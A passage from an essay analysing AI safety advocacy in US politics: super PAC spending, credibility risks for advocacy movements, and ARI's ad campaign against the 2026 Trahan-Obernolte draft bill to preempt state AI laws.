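Groups that worry about credibility could stay out of elections and still lobby officials or organise the public. If they backed no candidates, voters would have less reason to connect their warnings to a party. Accusations of regulatory capture would continue, because Sacks and Andreessen made them before the donations, and companies can influence rules just by supplying expertise.

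Expert advice alone once achieved a lot. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, credits repeated meetings with AI safety advocates for then British prime minister Rishi Sunak's decisions to found an AI safety institute and host an international summit. He thinks this method has stopped working in the main AI countries, partly because advocates can no longer be the first to explain AI to politicians.

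Leicht attributes the Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws partly to public opposition from conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Blackburn, and argues that senators took it seriously because it looked spontaneous. If rich AI safety donors had organised it, he thinks, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as manufactured. By that reasoning, paying for a mass movement carries much the same risk as paying for a super PAC.

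Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for building a broad movement. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that if AI safety advocates stay out of politics, Congress will write AI laws without them. But a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, and in a 2025 poll every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Organisers therefore plan to campaign on jobs, children and data centres. Leicht fears that any law such a movement won would leave out catastrophic risk.

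Movements can damage their credibility without spending on elections. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, an activist group. PauseAI condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with its new director of public engagement after clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language.

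### Do the advertisements match the warnings?

Donors can also control the content of their ads. The super PACs on both sides often leave AI out because, as Eth explains, they aim to change what politicians think is safe to support. People who care about candour may find it disturbing that a group warning of human extinction pays for ads about something else. But leaving AI out may keep voters from dividing along party lines over the warnings. If a super PAC ran an attack ad accusing a Republican senator of risking human extinction, her supporters would have a new reason to reject the idea that AI poses that risk.

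The sharpest dispute over what ads should say arose outside elections. In early summer 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft of a federal AI law. Leicht says it would have applied the most ambitious state rules for advanced AI nationwide, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models. In return, it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years.

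ARI ran ads against Trahan in her district. By Leicht's account, the ads ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht liked the draft and wanted safety groups to take it more seriously, so he isn't neutral, but ARI's own description is consistent with his. MacKenzie, writing for ARI in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, says the ads highlighted risks to children and civil rights and asked constituents to call Trahan and sign a petition. Carson argued that Congress could pass AI safeguards without sweeping away state protections.

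The timing is partly in ARI's favour. It announced the ads on a Monday, and Trahan and Obernolte published the draft that Thursday, so the first ads couldn't have discussed the final wording of the draft's safety provisions. But ARI's response after the text was out, as reported in MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, didn't mention those provisions either.

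Trahan also disputes what the ads implied. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports her view that federal law would cover the development of AI models, while states could still act against discrimination, deception and harm to consumers. If she is right, states could still have regulated many of the dangers in the ads. ARI thought the freeze would extend to laws protecting children and civil rights, and some state lawmakers feared it would affect their consumer and privacy laws. The two sides disagree about where "development" ends, which is hard to explain in an ad.

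Carson used a party cue in his statement about the campaign, saying that the industry and the Trump administration would love a Democrat to advance "their plan to freeze state AI laws". That may be an effective appeal to voters in a Democratic district, but it presents an AI policy as Trump's, an association that Public First's Republican super PAC is trying to avoid. Opposition to preemption was bipartisan. In June, 104 Democratic and 98 Republican state legislators, plus one independent, asked Congress to remove it from the draft.

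A critic could also compare the ads with Public First Action's campaign for Blackburn about four months earlier. One of the bills it promoted aimed to write into law the national framework Trump called for in an executive order targeting state AI laws. The two bills may differ in ways that justify supporting one and opposing the other, but voters who saw only the ads wouldn't know.

Leicht asks how many co-sponsors the campaign scared away but has no count, and he thinks the bill would almost certainly have failed anyway. He worries more about the next politician who cares about catastrophic risk and is willing to make concessions for progress on it. She may also start to doubt the warnings. If a group tells her that AI could kill everyone, then attacks a bill without mentioning the part meant to reduce that danger, she could reasonably wonder how much the danger matters to the group. ARI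 may have judged that preemption was too much to accept in exchange for that part of the bill, but it didn't compare the two in its public statements.

Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI also opposed preemption. According to ArcaMax, he praised the draft for being bipartisan and for its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said it fell short. A legislator who read his statement would have learned what the group feared and what it refused to give up in exchange, which would have been harder to fit into a television ad.
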